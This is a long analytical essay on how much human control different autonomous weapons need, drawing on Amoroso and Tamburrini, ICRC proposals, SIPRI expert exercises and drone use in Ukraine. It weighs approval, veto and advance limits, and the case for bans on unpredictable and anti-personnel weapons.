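Approval is the first form of control to weaken when time is short. Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 15 km away (the numbers are invented for illustration). The missile arrives in 50 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, and in about 17 seconds at 900. If the system needs 5 seconds to establish a track, and the ship must fire at least 6 seconds before impact, the crew has 39 seconds to decide about the slower missile and less than 6 for the faster one. Tripling the speed cuts the decision time to about a seventh because the 11 seconds for tracking and firing stay the same.

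Several slow missiles that arrive together can be as difficult for a crew to check as one fast missile. If the crew has 39 seconds and needs 10 seconds to check each missile, it can check three but not a fourth.

As response time shrinks, veto stops working soon after approval does, because a crew without time to assess a shot cannot stop it either. The crew can still switch the gun off after a bad shot, but otherwise the ship depends on advance limits and design control. The captain decides when to turn on the automatic mode and which directions the gun covers, and an altitude limit can exclude cruising airliners. These settings need as much care as an approval would. In 2003, Patriot crews were working with criteria so broad that a friendly jet could meet them.

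Earlier detection can restore some of the time. To give the crew 20 seconds with the faster missile, the navy would have to detect it at about 28 km, perhaps from an aircraft or another ship. The time a crew has therefore depends partly on which sensors its navy has bought.

Attackers usually have time for a person to approve the target before launch, even when the weapon is fast. If a missile flies at 900 metres per second but its target is a bridge, its owners can take as long as they like to decide. They may have to hurry if the target is a rocket launcher that will drive off in ten minutes, but someone can examine a picture of it in that time.

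Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give another reason to keep attacks slow enough for people to follow. If the autonomous weapons of two hostile states react to each other faster than anyone can intervene, they could start a war that neither government intended. Their example of a human safeguard is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

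### Type of target

The type of target determines how much a sensor reading can establish. Almost anything flying towards a ship at 300 metres per second, just above the waves, is a weapon. An object shaped like a tank is usually a tank, but its crew may have abandoned it or be trying to surrender. A person carrying a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target.

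Advance limits and design control become less reliable in the same order, because both depend on categories that people define before the attack. A target profile written the day before cannot establish whether a particular man is surrendering, but someone who can see him may be able to. Attacks on people therefore need approval more than attacks on missiles do.

How the target was found also matters. A bridge on a target list has already gone through human checks, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed, whereas nobody has checked a vehicle that a drone comes across by chance. Defensive weapons have an advantage because an object's approach is some evidence that it is hostile, but that evidence can mislead, as it did the crew of the Vincennes.

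Using an autonomous weapon in a suitable place can reduce some of its risks. South Korea's Super aEgis II, a robotic gun that guards the border with North Korea, can reportedly operate without human involvement in a zone where civilians are not supposed to be. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require a person to approve each target there, because even with no civilians present, the gun could shoot someone who is wounded or surrendering.

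### Predictability, opacity and learning

A weapon is unpredictable if its users cannot forecast what it will do, and opaque if they cannot find out why it did something. Machine learning can make a weapon both, but a weapon can also be one without the other. A landmine's mechanism is easy to understand, yet the soldier who lays it cannot predict who will step on it. An image classifier's decisions may be impossible to explain even if it makes mistakes at a steady, known rate in the conditions its testers covered.

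British military doctrine used to hold that people who knew an automatic weapon's rules could foresee everything it would do, whereas they could predict only the overall activity of an autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that even a weapon with fixed rules reacts to its surroundings, which are hard to predict in a city. Predictability therefore depends on where people use the weapon, and a crude weapon can be quite predictable over an empty sea.

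Unpredictability undermines advance limits and design control, because a commander can't estimate the expected harm from an error rate that may not hold. Approval can partly compensate for this, because a person can see that the "tank" on the screen is a bulldozer without knowing how the software works. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini cite research in which deliberately altered inputs caused image-recognition systems to make errors, and they add that a human operator would easily detect such mistakes. But approval catches only errors that are visible to the operator. If the software crops out a family standing beside the bulldozer, the operator can't protect them.

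Opacity is a bigger problem for people who have to question the machine's output, such as operators and investigators. Amoroso and Tamburrini want designers to build weapons that show how they process data and give reasons for the targets they propose. This would help operators notice a weak reason, but they would still need their own view of the target, because an explanation from the same software is not independent evidence. If an explanation is missing but the weapon recorded its sensor data, investigators can partly compensate by running the data through the software again to see what changes the result.

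When a weapon keeps learning after activation, design control weakens most, because the weapon that carries out the strike is no longer the one that engineers tested and lawyers reviewed. Limits on area and time can still work if separate software enforces them, but a limit on target types loses its meaning when the weapon can change what counts as a match. Operator approval is a poor substitute because the operator's knowledge of the weapon's typical mistakes also goes out of date. The obvious remedy is to stop the software from changing after launch.

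A weapon's software can also change between missions. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews, found that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their target-recognition software because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. An update that fixes one error can introduce another. Developers can easily test a new version on stored images, but those images cover only situations already recorded. At a minimum, forces should repeat those tests for every update, and a larger change to what the weapon recognises should lead to a new legal review.

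### Range and duration

A long flight weakens control much less than a long search does. Ukraine has used its Lyutyi attack drone against Russian oil refineries, and one operator described a target more than 1,250 km away. Before a mission, the operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages with satellite images, details of air defences and a minute-by-minute schedule. When CSIS published its study in March 2025, the drone could fly parts of the route by itself, but the final approach was mainly manual. Because a refinery doesn't move, people could choose the target carefully despite the distance.

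By contrast, the newer version of the radar-hunting Harpy can search an area for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that the conditions that justified the launch may change quickly in that time. The person who launched the munition also cannot reverse the decision unless it can be recalled.

A reliable link can solve this by letting someone approve the target or cancel the search. If the link works only now and then, designers could make the munition end its search unless a person renews permission every hour. A nine-hour mission would then become a series of one-hour searches. Renewal does little good if the person has learned nothing new about the area since last giving permission.

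### Dependence on a radio link

Remote approval and veto fail when an enemy jams the link that carries images to the operator and orders back to the weapon. The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on how armies respond, while evidence from elsewhere, such as the UN panel's report on the Kargu-2 in Libya, is thinner.

One response to jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it, which leaves no radio signal to jam. The pilot can see the target and change course until the end of the flight, but the length of the cable limits the drone's range. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

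Another response is to have the pilot choose the target before the link fails. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the video feed and flipped a switch, and the software then tracked the truck and steered the drone towards it. Russian portable jammers typically cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, while the software can recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat, so the pilot can often choose before the drone comes within the jammer's range. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one or two drones could often do a job that had taken eight or nine.

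Those figures measure whether drones reach their targets, not whether the targets were lawful. They do show that an army can gain a lot from autonomy without letting software choose what to attack. The pilot has approved one particular truck but gives up the chance to change course or cancel during the last stretch. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers the last kilometre in 40 seconds. A child could run up to the truck in that time, but artillery crews accept a similar risk while a shell is in the air.

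The third response is to let the software choose the target. Ukrinform's *ШІ проти ворожого тилу* (June 2026) relayed an explanation from Ukraine's defence ministry of how drones strike up to 200 km behind the front. As the drone nears its assigned map square, the software takes over. If the target is an air-defence position, the software identifies a launcher or radar and locks on, and the drone dives. The software chooses the target itself if planners sent the drone to look for any launcher in the square, but if they had already identified a particular battery, it only finds that battery's parts.

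Valle (2026) reported that month, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that pilots still steered drones manually to the target area, and thought that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military. But soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade had said in March that the Bumblebee drones they were already using could pick out a target, lock on and strike it with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026).

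On 6 July, Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, sets out the evidence that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the about six drones in the group was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The computer in the drone that killed the three people was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see its stored terrain images and its code, which showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts told the newspaper these were probably the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

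The investigators believe that an operator programmes such a drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then picks the final target there, such as propane tanks. If so, a person sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and the software may have found what its makers wanted it to find. The deaths would then be poor evidence that machines misidentify targets, and stronger evidence of what operators lose without a link to the drone, because nobody could see who was at the station or call off the attack. Requiring an operator's approval would not have saved anyone if the operator was willing to bomb the station anyway.

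In the third example, the pilot can still approve the drone's target despite jamming if the drone locks on before losing contact. The drone can then strike the truck the pilot chose, and its designers can make it break off if it loses sight of that truck instead of looking for another. The pilot cannot approve the target if the drone has to find it after losing contact.

### Number of weapons per supervisor

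One person can approve targets for only a limited number of weapons. Suppose each drone presents a target every 120 seconds and checking one takes 20 seconds (again, the numbers are invented). Each drone takes up a sixth of the supervisor's time, so six drones fill all of it. If a proper check takes 60 seconds because the supervisor consults a second source, two drones fill all of the supervisor's time.

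Even six is too many in practice, because targets don't arrive at neat intervals. If they turn up at random and each takes equally long to check, queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

Average wait = ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here s is the time per check and ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that the checks take up.

| Drones | Share of time spent checking (ρ) | Average wait |
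|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Under approval, an overloaded supervisor delays strikes, and targets may escape. This pressures the supervisor to check faster, which makes automation bias more likely. Under veto, the drones strike unless the supervisor stops them. If each drone strikes 30 seconds after presenting a target, a 20-second check has to begin within 10 seconds. When several targets appear together, some drones strike before the supervisor has looked at their targets. With twelve drones, the supervisor could examine at most half the targets.

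Commanders can send fewer drones at a time or assign more supervisors. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, so supervisors may be easier to find than pilots were. But someone who learned the controls in half an hour may not know how the software fails, and in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much.

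Commanders can also approve targets in groups. This works for four tanks that an officer can see in one picture, but a group of forty people would take far longer to examine. Tight advance limits can replace most of the supervisor's work when the targets are missiles or other objects that need little checking, but not when the targets are people. In that case, a force has to use no more drones than its supervisors can oversee.

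### Different levels of control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini turn these differences into a set of rules. They start from five levels of control, which they adapted from Noel Sharkey and ordered from the most human control to the least:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a human chooses between them.
3. Software selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
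4. Software selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 to 3 are forms of approval, level 4 is veto, and at level 5 people rely on advance limits and design control, followed by after-action review. The default is level 1 or 2. Approving a single suggestion, as at level 3, is therefore an exception, which fits Sharkey's worry that people accept what a machine suggests.

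States could agree on if-then rules that relax the default for particular weapons and uses. The "if" part covers what the weapon attacks and for what purpose, where it operates, and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in orderly surroundings, a human must supervise it and be able to override its choices.

Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest several conditions for such exceptions. Level 4 may be acceptable only for weapons that solely defend against objects. Level 3 may be enough for targets that people chose during planning, if an operator confirms that no change since then affects the attack's legality. It may also be enough for attacks on people, or on objects with people inside, in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. Loitering, learning and swarming are reasons for stricter control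 because they make a weapon less predictable.

In their earlier version, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, they considered level 4 for weapons that defend places or vehicles with people in them, without requiring the targets to be objects. That wording might have covered a gun that protects a base from approaching gunmen, but the later wording would not.

Level 5 is unacceptable in almost all cases. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider limits on area and time sufficient only if they are tight enough for people to reliably trace each targeting decision to the operator. A salvo of missiles meets this standard if the operator has already identified a specific line of tanks and the missiles only divide the tanks among themselves. The British Brimstone missile does not meet it when searching for targets inside a box the operator has drawn on a map, even though the missile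 cannot loiter and the operator must already believe the box contains targets.

This is stricter than preventing harm requires. Where only enemy warships can match the profile, having a person approve each target may not prevent any wrongful strikes. The better reason for requiring approval there is dignity, because people are on board and someone should still be able to refuse the strike. The framework also doesn't settle some combinations, such as how much control a purely defensive gun needs if it also learns.

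### The case for a single standard

A single standard would avoid arguments over which exception applies. If a human must approve every target, nobody has to decide whether a weapon is defensive, whether a landscape is orderly enough or whether a truck counts as an uninhabited object. Soldiers can remember the rule under stress, and investigators can check every strike for the same thing, whether a human approved the target.

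A single standard is also harder to evade. When rules differ by type of weapon, a state can describe an attack drone as mobile convoy defence, or call a weapon "anti-materiel" even though it attacks vehicles with drivers in them. Changing a software setting can move a weapon from one category to another. Other states can also cite each exception as a precedent for their own.

The standard is hard to choose. If it requires human approval of every target, crews can't defend ships against fast missiles, and states that own missile defences would refuse the rule or break it. Requiring only a human veto would permit these defences, but it would also allow a swarm to hunt people under a supervisor who can't keep up. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that faster attack weapons would eventually make such supervision illusory.

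The Dutch government has favoured a standard based on planning, under which commanders exercise meaningful control when they prepare the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this standard has some use for targets that planners know about and can map. It works badly for targets that appear during the mission, and it places no restriction on the weapon after launch. At that stage a state still owes civilians protection but may no longer be able to provide it.

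The advantages of a single standard come mostly from a strict rule that applies unless someone can prove that an exception applies. The differentiated approach can keep those advantages because its default is already uniform. If the exceptions form a short, closed list and depend on facts that outsiders can check, a state that wants to evade the rule has to argue that its weapon is on the list. Amoroso and Tamburrini make the same point against the ICRC's proposal, which sets prohibitions and constraints but has no strict default for the cases in between.

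However, their own procedure would require states to agree internationally on every exception. States that own missile defences would hardly accept a default that outlaws those systems until everyone else consents to an exception. The original agreement would therefore have to include the exception for missile defence, with later ones added separately.

### Leaving the choice to commanders

Many militaries would prefer to let commanders choose the form of control. A commander knows things that diplomats writing a rule years earlier can't, such as whether the enemy is jamming, how many trained supervisors are available and whether refugees are on the road. A rigid rule can also cause harm. If it forces a commander to use a radio-controlled drone that often misses, instead of one with better guidance that would hit the target the pilot chose, the extra explosions may kill bystanders.

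Commanders also have their own reasons to want control. An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong object wastes ammunition and may hit friendly troops. For example, an early version of the Brimstone missile could only find targets by itself, and according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, it was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

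But the rules of engagement made the difference, and commanders can ask for looser ones in a war they might lose. The United States has already combined differentiated rules with discretion. As Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the Pentagon's 2012 directive, it allowed supervised autonomy for defending bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, though not for selecting people as targets, and senior officials could override that policy. A limit that officials can lift gives little protection in the situations where they most want to lift it.

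Commanders' local knowledge is a good reason to let them tighten control but a weaker reason to let them loosen it, because they gain the military advantage while civilians on the other side bear most of the risk. Rules could set a minimum level of control for each kind of use and let commanders demand more.

### The four example weapons

On this approach, the four weapons from the beginning need different controls.

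| Weapon | Characteristics that matter most | Control to rely on | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Seconds to react; targets are missiles; crew on board | Advance limits and design control, with a veto over further firing | Waiting for approval of each shot could sink the ship. Few civilian objects match a well-chosen profile, and the crew can switch the gun off |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Search of up to nine hours; narrow target profile; no human confirmation after launch | A small area and a short search, with approval wherever a link is possible | The attacker is rarely in immediate danger and can usually wait. The profile excludes most objects, but people may live near the radar and information goes out of date |
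| Drone that loses its link | Jamming near the target; target may move | Approval of one particular object before the link fails | Software can follow an object that the pilot chose. If it loses the object, it should break off |
| Swarm that attacks people | Targets' status can change in seconds; many targets at once; hard to predict | Approval of each target, with no more drones than the supervisors can handle | A profile can't establish that someone is surrendering, and authorising the whole sortie approves nobody in particular |

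Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably agree with the table about the missile defence and the jammed drone. They would be stricter about the radar-hunting munition, because they treat loitering as a reason not to relax their default and reject level 5 unless the limits are extremely tight. The table allows this munition a short search without a link because a radar signal is unusually good evidence of what the target is. Allowing the same for a munition that looks for trucks would be much harder to defend. The swarm would need at least approval to be acceptable, and some states want to prohibit such weapons altogether.

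### When designers choose the obstacle

People choose most of a weapon's characteristics, although the analysis above treats them as fixed. If a rule exempts weapons from human approval because they are too fast or have no communications link, builders have a reason to make weapons faster and leave out the link.

Armies already have military reasons to do the second. Jamming over Kyiv blocks Shahed attack drones that rely on satellite navigation or radio, but autonomous ones still reach the city, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. A few days before the attack on the petrol station, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the Molniyas may also evade the usual early-warning detectors. A drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect and to stop. A legal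 excuse would add to these incentives, which McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries will push human targeting aside completely.

Knowing who created the obstacle to control helps in deciding whether to relax an approval requirement. A ship's crew has 6 seconds to respond because an enemy built a missile that flies at 900 metres per second. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no operator because their makers gave them no means of contacting one. Relaxing the requirement for such drones would reward makers for removing human control, a problem that does not arise with the ship.

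Even if a state left out the antenna only because the enemy jams radio, it had other options, and Ukraine's cables and lock-on software show that some of them let a human choose the target. Waiting for approval is also more dangerous for a ship under attack, whose crew may die within seconds, than for an attacker, who loses one attack and can often try again or use another weapon. Losing an attack still matters, especially to Ukraine, whose officials told CSIS that they want machines to replace soldiers in combat because Russia has far more people. But that loss justifies some autonomy in steering and navigation more easily than in choosing targets.

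It is sometimes better to limit a weapon's characteristic than to look for a form of control that can cope with it. Governance could cap how long a weapon may search, forbid software changes during a mission, limit the number of drones per supervisor, and allow a drone that loses contact to continue its attack only if a person has already chosen the target. Each limit keeps some other form of control workable.

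Capping the speed of missiles would make less sense. States want fast missiles to get past defences, regardless of the rules on human control, and slowing a missile gives its owner no more control if the target was chosen before launch. For attack weapons, it is enough to reject speed as an excuse for skipping human checks. If software selects targets too quickly for anyone to check them, its designers can make it wait until someone has.

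The hardest cases are attacks on mobile military targets far behind the front, where a control cable won't reach, jamming is heavy and the target's exact location is unknown. Requiring human approval in these cases would rule out some attacks on lawful and important targets. A narrow exception seems reasonable for targets that hardly any civilian objects resemble, if the attack is limited to a short time and a small area that planners have recently checked. The exception should not cover people, or trucks, which civilians also drive. To attack either, an army would have to keep a person in contact with the weapon until someone has chosen the target.

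## Weapons that control may not make acceptable

A rule that a person must choose each human target would bar armies from using weapons that select human targets on their own, but not from building them. Some governments and humanitarian organisations want to ban certain autonomous weapons altogether, however carefully commanders plan to use them. To justify such a ban, they have to show why no form of human control would make these weapons acceptable.

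### The two-tier proposal

Under a two-tier approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require particular forms of control over the rest. Arms control treaties often combine prohibitions and restrictions, but states disagree about what belongs in each tier for autonomous weapons (Bruun, 2024, *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*). One proposal would ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. Another would put rules for developing weapons in one tier and rules for using them in the other.

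The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, proposes two bans for the first tier, one on unpredictable autonomous weapons and one on anti-personnel ones. Any other autonomous weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Rules would also limit where it searches, how long it searches and how many strikes it makes. A supervisor would have to be able to switch it off or, if that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

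Human Rights Watch also wants states to ban weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. Any ambiguity in the phrase "meaningful human control" would make the ban ambiguous too.

### Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate

People can't aim a weapon at a lawful target, or limit the harm it does, without some idea of what it will strike. The ICRC calls using a weapon without that knowledge "tantamount to blind firing".

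IHL already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, as well as indiscriminate attacks with otherwise lawful weapons. In one of the ICRC's examples, a commander activates a weapon against enemy military vehicles without knowing what else could trigger it. That attack is indiscriminate, even if using the same weapon in an empty desert would be lawful.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used in ways that prevent people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS already included a ban on using autonomous weapons when users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as IHL requires. States can accept that rule fairly easily because it applies existing law to a new kind of weapon, but they disagree about how much a user has to understand.

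The ICRC expects weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, to fail its test. It objects that commanders could predict a complex swarm's behaviour only as probabilities. But gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land, and they can fire lawfully because they know how widely shells scatter. A swarm's unpredictability is worse only if nobody knows the probabilities, or if the enemy can change them by doing something that testers never tried.

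Experts also disagree about machine learning in weapons. In January 2024, Bruun's institute, SIPRI, brought 22 of them to Stockholm, most of them specialists in IHL, to assess imaginary loitering munitions. One munition used fixed rules to recognise tanks and was right 85% of the time. A version trained with machine learning was right 95% of the time but less predictable. About half the experts would have ruled out the second version in all circumstances, and the others would have allowed it within strict limits on area and time.

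There can be a good reason to reject the second munition even though it makes a third as many errors as the first. A commander can plan around the first munition's errors if they all involve farm machinery, as with Wood's anti-tank weapon, but not around the second munition's errors if nobody knows what they have in common. A ban should therefore depend more on whether tests can show when and where a weapon fails than on whether anyone can explain its inner workings.

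The experts largely agreed that a weapon must not keep learning after activation. Weapons that do are the clearest case for a ban on unpredictable weapons, because earlier tests no longer show how they fail.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes wording for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. States would prohibit the development and use of any autonomous weapon that responds to the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words closely follow the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The proposed ban would have no exception for accurate weapons or for places without civilians.

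According to the ICRC (2026), the CCW Review Conference failed in November to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. In early December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, urged states to revisit the anti-personnel ban.

The ICRC argues on legal grounds that a weapon can't reliably recognise the people whom IHL protects. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy to get medical care.

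Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on their intentions. In the ICRC's example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The theft is grounds for soldiers to attack if the thief is taking the weapons to the enemy, but not if the thief wants to sell them. No sensor can detect which the thief intends, and soldiers often can't tell either, although they can wait, call out or ask someone who knows the area.

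A person's status can also change within seconds, but the user of an autonomous weapon must judge the attack when activating the weapon. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors. Using such a swarm might then violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

SIPRI's experts split evenly over a munition that could search for soldiers in trenches for up to 20 minutes, with no communications and no civilians nearby. Those who would allow it argued that the user, not the weapon, judges whether the soldiers are lawful targets, and that existing practice includes some delay between that judgement and the strike. Artillery does involve such a delay, but a shell is usually in the air for a minute or two at most. In 20 minutes, many more soldiers could be wounded or decide to surrender, so the argument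 supports only a much shorter search.

All the experts rejected a munition that would identify civilians taking part in the fighting by whether they carried a weapon and had an "offensive posture", and then attack them. A few thought they might assess it differently if it responded to people who were firing.

### Proliferation and the moral objection

The proliferation argument concerns people outside the battles that armies build these weapons for. Police might use them, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire or modify them. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons can be fairly cheap and easy to develop.

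Low cost increases the danger and makes a ban less effective. A treaty can't stop a group from building its own weapon, perhaps by retraining truck-recognition software to recognise people. A ban could still reduce the number of finished weapons that armies sell, lose or give away. The 1997 ban on landmines shows that partial success is worth having. The ICRC acknowledges that landmines have not disappeared, partly because military powers won't give them up before their rivals do, but far fewer people have been killed or injured by them since the ban.

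The moral objection is partly the familiar one about dignity. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports an ICRC expert as saying that anti-personnel autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) also argues that these weapons are unfair because the people with the least power to make them or defend themselves will suffer most. That is plausible, but the same is true of bombers, so this argument is mainly an objection to unequal power in war.

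Human Rights Watch also objects to algorithmic bias. If software recognises members of one ethnic group less accurately, for example, they may face more wrongful strikes. Soldiers can be prejudiced too, but a flaw in shared software affects every weapon that runs it.

### The limit to military objectives by nature

An object can be a military objective for four reasons. A tank is one by nature. A hill may be one because of its location, a hotel because troops are using it, and a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military objectives by nature.

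The August working paper explains why with the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers. The status of such a bus is much less stable than a tank's. Suppose planners see the bus taking troops to the front in the morning and add its shape to a munition's target profile. The bus can be a lawful target while it carries the troops, but by the afternoon it is back on its usual route and is a civilian object again. Its shape hasn't changed, so the munition would still attack it.

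Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. The ICRC's position paper points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of an enemy submarine. But civilians fleeing the fighting may drive trucks of the same shape as the enemy's.

More than half of SIPRI's experts would never let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military only because of their location, purpose or use. The others thought whether to allow such attacks should depend on where the target is, how valuable it is and what other weapons are available.

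This limit would restrict armies less than it seems to. If officers have picked out a particular bus, a munition that only steers towards it isn't choosing from a class of targets, so it falls outside paragraph 25. Armies could no longer send a munition to look for any bus that might be carrying soldiers. That would help forces that travel in civilian pick-up trucks and might encourage others to do the same, which would put civilian drivers in more danger. Requiring a person to approve each truck as a target would reduce this advantage without putting every truck on the road at risk.

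The limit also rules out targeting people, because it permits attacks only on objects. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* treats an earlier version of this limit as a response to the problems with anti-personnel weapons. But the limit applies only to use, whereas the proposed ban would also prohibit states from developing such weapons.

### The case against new prohibitions

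Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. Using a weapon that can't recognise surrender may already be illegal where soldiers are likely to surrender. If a weapon can recognise surrender, the legal reason for banning it largely disappears.

The ICRC partly agrees. It bases its recommendations on existing IHL and thinks rigorous national reviews should already lead to many of the same limits, but it points out that states disagree about what the law requires. The SIPRI exercise supports this, because people who knew the law well split evenly over the soldiers in the trenches. One country's reviewers could therefore approve a weapon that another's would reject. The same split makes it hard to claim that existing law forbids every anti-personnel autonomous weapon, so a complete ban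 needs reasons beyond the current rules.

Opponents also argue that a ban would give up possible humanitarian gains. The United States has said that keeping autonomous weapons out of populated areas could be counterproductive. A more accurate weapon with a smaller warhead, used to defend against an attack there, might endanger fewer civilians than a conventional one. The ICRC (2026) replies in an advocacy paper that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That devastation shows that advanced weapons don't guarantee restraint, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons do more harm than the weapons armies would otherwise have used.

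A better reply is that, under a ban, the army could still use the same accurate drone with a person approving each target. The only lives lost because of the ban would therefore be those that autonomy itself would have saved. There could be some such deaths, especially if jamming cut the drone's radio link and the army used artillery instead.

Opponents can also argue that states should wait because better sensors may remove the danger. The history of landmines offers some support for waiting. States first restricted mines in 1980 and added rules in 1996 on fencing, monitoring and how long mines may stay active. Most states then decided that these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. But a weapon with a camera might learn to recognise a child, which a mine that reacts to weight can't do.

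However, if states wait and armies come to depend on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, a ban will be much harder to achieve, even if the hoped-for sensors are never developed. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before their use became widespread, so no army had to give up a weapon it relied on. The ban also left states free to develop lasers for use against equipment.

### A sentry gun and a drone aimed at a tank

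A sentry gun in a fenced zone without civilians, like the one on South Korea's border, is a difficult case for supporters of the anti-personnel ban. If the fence keeps civilians out, the gun may endanger fewer of them than many weapons that would remain lawful, though it could still shoot someone wounded or surrendering.

However, the ban would also impose little burden here. The gun doesn't move, so engineers can connect it to an operator by cable, and an intruder on foot usually takes long enough to cross the zone for someone to approve the target. Existing law may already require this. In the ICRC's view, attackers can't blame their choice of weapon for failing to take a precaution if they could feasibly have used one that let a person intervene.

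A mass assault is a harder case, because nobody could approve hundreds of targets individually in time. An officer who saw the assault could order the gun to fire on that formation. This might take the gun outside paragraph 25, since a person would have determined the group, but the gun would still have to spare anyone in the formation who surrendered. The fence also does not address proliferation, because the owner could later move the gun to a border that refugees cross in peacetime.

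The moral objection is harder to defend in the case of a drone that searches for crewed tanks. Most of SIPRI's experts accepted a munition that could search for tanks in an area free of civilians for up to two hours without a radio link. Some would have allowed it to attack only large, stationary targets of significant military value. A few objected because there are people inside a tank.

Those few have a point. Under the ICRC's wording, the drone is not an anti-personnel weapon, because its target profile represents a vehicle. But the drone may kill the vehicle's crew, so if dignity requires a ban on the gun, it seems to require one on the drone too.

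The legal and proliferation arguments give better reasons to treat weapons that target vehicles differently from weapons that target people. A sensor can establish much more about a tank than about a person, and a drone that recognises only tanks would be little use to a police force or a criminal gang. The drone could still attack a crew that was trying to surrender, but a short search time and a radio link would reduce that risk. A ban on autonomous attacks against anything with people inside would also cover warships, which armed forces already attack with autonomous weapons.

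### If recognition became reliable

If sensors could recognise surrender, wounds and signs of civilian status as reliably as a careful soldier standing nearby, this would affect each argument differently.

| Argument | Effect of reliable recognition |
|---|---|
| Nobody can anticipate the weapon's effects | Weaker if the software stays fixed, but unchanged if it keeps learning |
| The weapon may attack people who are surrendering or wounded | Much weaker |
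| The weapon may attack civilians | Weaker, except where a person's status depends on their intentions |
| The software may be biased | Weaker if recognition is equally reliable for every group |
| A bus may have returned to civilian use | Weaker only if the sensor can tell who is using the bus |
| The weapon may spread to police, criminals and armed groups | No weaker, and in some cases stronger |
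| Killing by profile violates dignity | Unchanged |
| A ban gives up humanitarian gains | Stronger |

The part of the ICRC's legal position that requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful would also still apply, because it does not depend on how well the machine performs. But if machines made fewer mistakes than people, civilians could again ask why they should face a greater risk so that a human makes the decision.

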